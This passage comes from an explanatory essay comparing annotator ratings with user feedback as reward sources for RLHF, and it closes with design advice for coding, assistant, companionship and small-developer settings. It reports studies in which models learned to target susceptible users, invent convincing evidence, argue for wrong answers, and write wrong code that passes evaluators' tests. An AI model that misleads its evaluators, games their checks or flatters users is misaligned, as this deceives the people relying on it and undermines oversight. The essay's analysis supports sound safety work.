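In the simulations by Williams and colleagues, the model could target a susceptible 2% of users because each user rated their own conversations. To see why this matters, suppose, with invented numbers, that 2% of judges approve of a harmful reply 90% of the time and a sound one 40% of the time. Everyone else approves of the harmful reply 10% of the time and the sound one 80%.

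If the model can't distinguish the 2% of users who are susceptible from the rest, the harmful reply gets an average approval of 0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.1 = 0.116, and the sound one gets 0.792. Approval is therefore highest when everyone gets the sound reply. If the model can distinguish them, approval is highest, at 0.802, when susceptible users get the harmful reply and everyone else gets the sound one. A developer would hardly notice the gain of 0.01, even though it comes from giving every susceptible user the harmful reply.

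Using annotators usually prevents this kind of targeting, because a stranger's request contains no clue about who will rate the answer. But Anthropic's workers wrote the messages themselves and then chose between the replies, so the model's input included the judge's own writing. Because a few people supplied most of the data, the model could in principle have learned some of their individual tastes. OpenAI's contractors rate other people's conversations, which avoids the problem. A developer could get the same protection from volunteers who rate conversations that other users have agreed to share.

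### Annotators can be misled too

Hiding the judge's identity doesn't help against weaknesses that most judges share. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether ordinary RLHF teaches models to convince people of wrong answers. Their models answered questions about long passages or wrote programs, and the team knew which answers were correct.

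For the questions, the model chose between two answers and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors or students, could read the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. For the programs, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes each and could write and run their own tests. The team paid more for correct verdicts and didn't tell evaluators whether a model had been trained with RLHF.

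| Reward used in training | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions: human judgements of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions: votes from Chatbot Arena users | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs: passing two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, while correctness barely improved. The second row comes from a kind of user feedback, because on Chatbot Arena people submit their own prompts and vote for the better of two models' replies. Acceptance of wrong answers rose almost as much in that row as in the first (23.5 points against 24.1), so neither source of judgements protected people from being misled on this task.

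The evaluators spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF and wrote more tests for them, so they had not become careless. But these programs were harder to read, and wrong ones could pass every test the evaluators wrote. When answering questions, the trained model invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers.

When Wen and colleagues instead trained on whether answers were actually correct, accuracy improved and wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that the imperfect reward was the cause. The models were small, with 7 billion parameters, and the evaluators worked under time limits. The program reward was an automatic imitation of how people check code, so the first two rows are better evidence about human judgements.

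A separate ethical score would not have caught these errors unless it also scored honesty, because a false claim about a passage doesn't break the usual rules about harm. Spot checks before release may miss them too, because a model that has learned to convince annotators could also convince human reviewers.

### What has changed since the 2023 survey

Casper and colleagues had already listed the fact that evaluators can be misled among RLHF's fundamental problems, meaning those that no improvement within RLHF can fully solve. Their definition of RLHF doesn't require paid annotators, so it also covers training on hearts, and replacing annotators with users leaves the fundamental problems in place. They also warn that companies with tight budgets will be tempted to use free data from their users, which may be biased or deliberately poisoned.

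Developers have made more progress on some of its other points:

- The survey cites an experiment in which people missed over half of the critical errors in summaries, even with unlimited time. For much of mathematics and programming, developers can now let a program check the answer instead. That doesn't help with personal advice.
- It says that a single reward function can't represent a diverse society. Researchers have since built datasets and reward models that show where people disagree, but developers still have to decide whose view prevails.
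- It found no public research on how the wording of annotators' instructions affects the result. Later work on SafeDPO suggests that the definition of helpfulness matters a great deal. OpenAI and Anthropic now publish their main rules, although the annotation guides in Cox's report became public only through a leak.
- It recommends scoring several objectives separately and using constraints. Safe RLHF did both later that year.
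- It was unsure whether AI graders could safely replace people, who had disagreed with AI feedback in up to 10%, 22% and 46% of cases in different experiments. Graders are now common, but developers still need human labels to check them.

The first and fourth changes favour neither annotators nor users. They reduce how much depends on either.

### Where direct comparisons exist

Meta's A/B test comes close to a direct comparison, but Meta added user feedback to RLHF rather than replacing RLHF with it. The versions trained on hearts received more hearts than the baseline but had lower annotator-based scores, so neither result shows which version left people better off.

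*WildReward* compared a reward model based on users' messages with a conventional one. The user-based model led to somewhat higher benchmark scores, so user feedback can compete as a source of general quality. But benchmark scores don't measure whether people benefited from the replies. Wen and colleagues compared two sources of judgements on the same questions, but the reward models differed in more than the source of the judgements.

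None of these experiments ran a decisive test, which would train two policies with the same budget, limit and ethical score. One policy would get the rest of its reward from annotators and the other from users. The researchers would then measure something neither policy was trained on, such as whether, a month later, people regretted following the advice.

### How laboratories combine the sources

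The largest laboratories don't treat this as a choice between two methods. OpenAI added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to ChatGPT's training as one reward among several. Its December 2025 *Update to GPT-5 System Card* lists information from users, human trainers and researchers among the training data for GPT-5.2. According to Cox, the contractors who rate ChatGPT's replies also train it to be less sycophantic and not to present itself as human. OpenAI thus uses annotators partly to correct sycophancy, which user ratings can encourage.

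Anthropic also uses several sources, including its written constitution and, as it confirmed to Cox, human review. Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) introduced a setting that lets people choose whether the company may use their chats to improve its models. The change covers consumer accounts but not business, government or education services, so this data excludes many people who use Claude at work. When a consumer gives a thumbs up or down, Anthropic stores the whole related conversation for up to five years, according to its *Is my data used for model training?* (2026). None of this shows how much weight either company gives to users' ratings.

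Checkable tasks have become a third main source of reward. Lambert (2026), in *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, describes current training after the base model as a combination of supervised examples, human preferences and rewards that a program can verify. Large runs now use about a million simulated environments. He cites estimates by the research firm SemiAnalysis that training after the base model grew from 5% of Anthropic's and OpenAI's combined computing in early 2024 to 55% in late 2026, while the share for base models fell from 67% to 7%. These estimates include all types of later training, so they don't show how much depends on human preferences.

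Some developers now train a separate specialist model for each domain and use the specialists to teach a single final model. This would let a developer reward the coding specialist based on test results and the conversational one based on annotators' judgements. The final model would still need its own ethical checks, because it may not learn all of the specialists' ethical constraints.

### Advice by situation

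For a coding tool, the main reward should come from running the code. The tests have to be thorough, and the developer should keep some out of training, since Wen and colleagues' model learned to fool people when two simple tests decided its reward. Whether the user keeps an edit can help show if the change was what they wanted, which tests often can't. A priority rule suits many ethical constraints here, because a program can check whether the model deleted files without permission or exposed a password. Annotators are most useful for reviewing readability and security. They shouldn't be the only security check, because Casper and colleagues cite evidence that people miss vulnerabilities introduced by AI coding assistants.

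A general assistant has no such test for most of its conversations. Annotators who rate other people's conversations are a better main source of reward than users, and AI graders can extend the annotators' judgements to more replies. Every reply should also get a separate ethical score that covers flattery and harm to third parties. User feedback is most useful at first for finding faults. OpenAI says that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, and a developer can investigate the cause without using the feedback as a reward. If user feedback is added to the reward, its weight should start small, and the developer should test the model for sycophancy at every increase.

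User feedback is most tempting to use in companionship products, where it is also least safe. Users react with hearts relatively often, but the model also learns a great deal about each user, and people can reward attention that makes them more dependent. Developers should not use immediate reactions or time spent as a direct target for reinforcement learning. Annotators with relevant professional experience should judge whole conversations, and growing dependence should have its own ethical score and limit. Developers should still ask users for feedback, but later, and about outcomes such as whether they are sleeping, seeing friends and glad they followed the advice. If the developer can't measure such outcomes, ordinary RLHF with an explicit ethical score is the better choice.

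A small developer may not get enough user feedback to have a choice. Meta's heart model used 100,000 replies with hearts. At one heart per thousand messages, collecting that many takes about 100 million messages. An app that sends 10,000 messages a day would get ten hearts daily and need 27 years. Even an A/B test of two versions with a million prompts each, the size of Meta's groups, would take 200 days.

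Such a developer should start with a model that someone else has trained with RLHF, write rules for the app's particular risks, and have an AI grader apply them. Buying 2,000 human comparisons at a dollar each would provide a useful check on the grader. Written complaints are the best user signal at this scale. If they are as common as in *WildReward*'s sample, the app will receive far more complaints than hearts, and a person can read some of the complaints every day. Each confirmed fault can become a test case or a new rule long before there is enough data to train a reward model.
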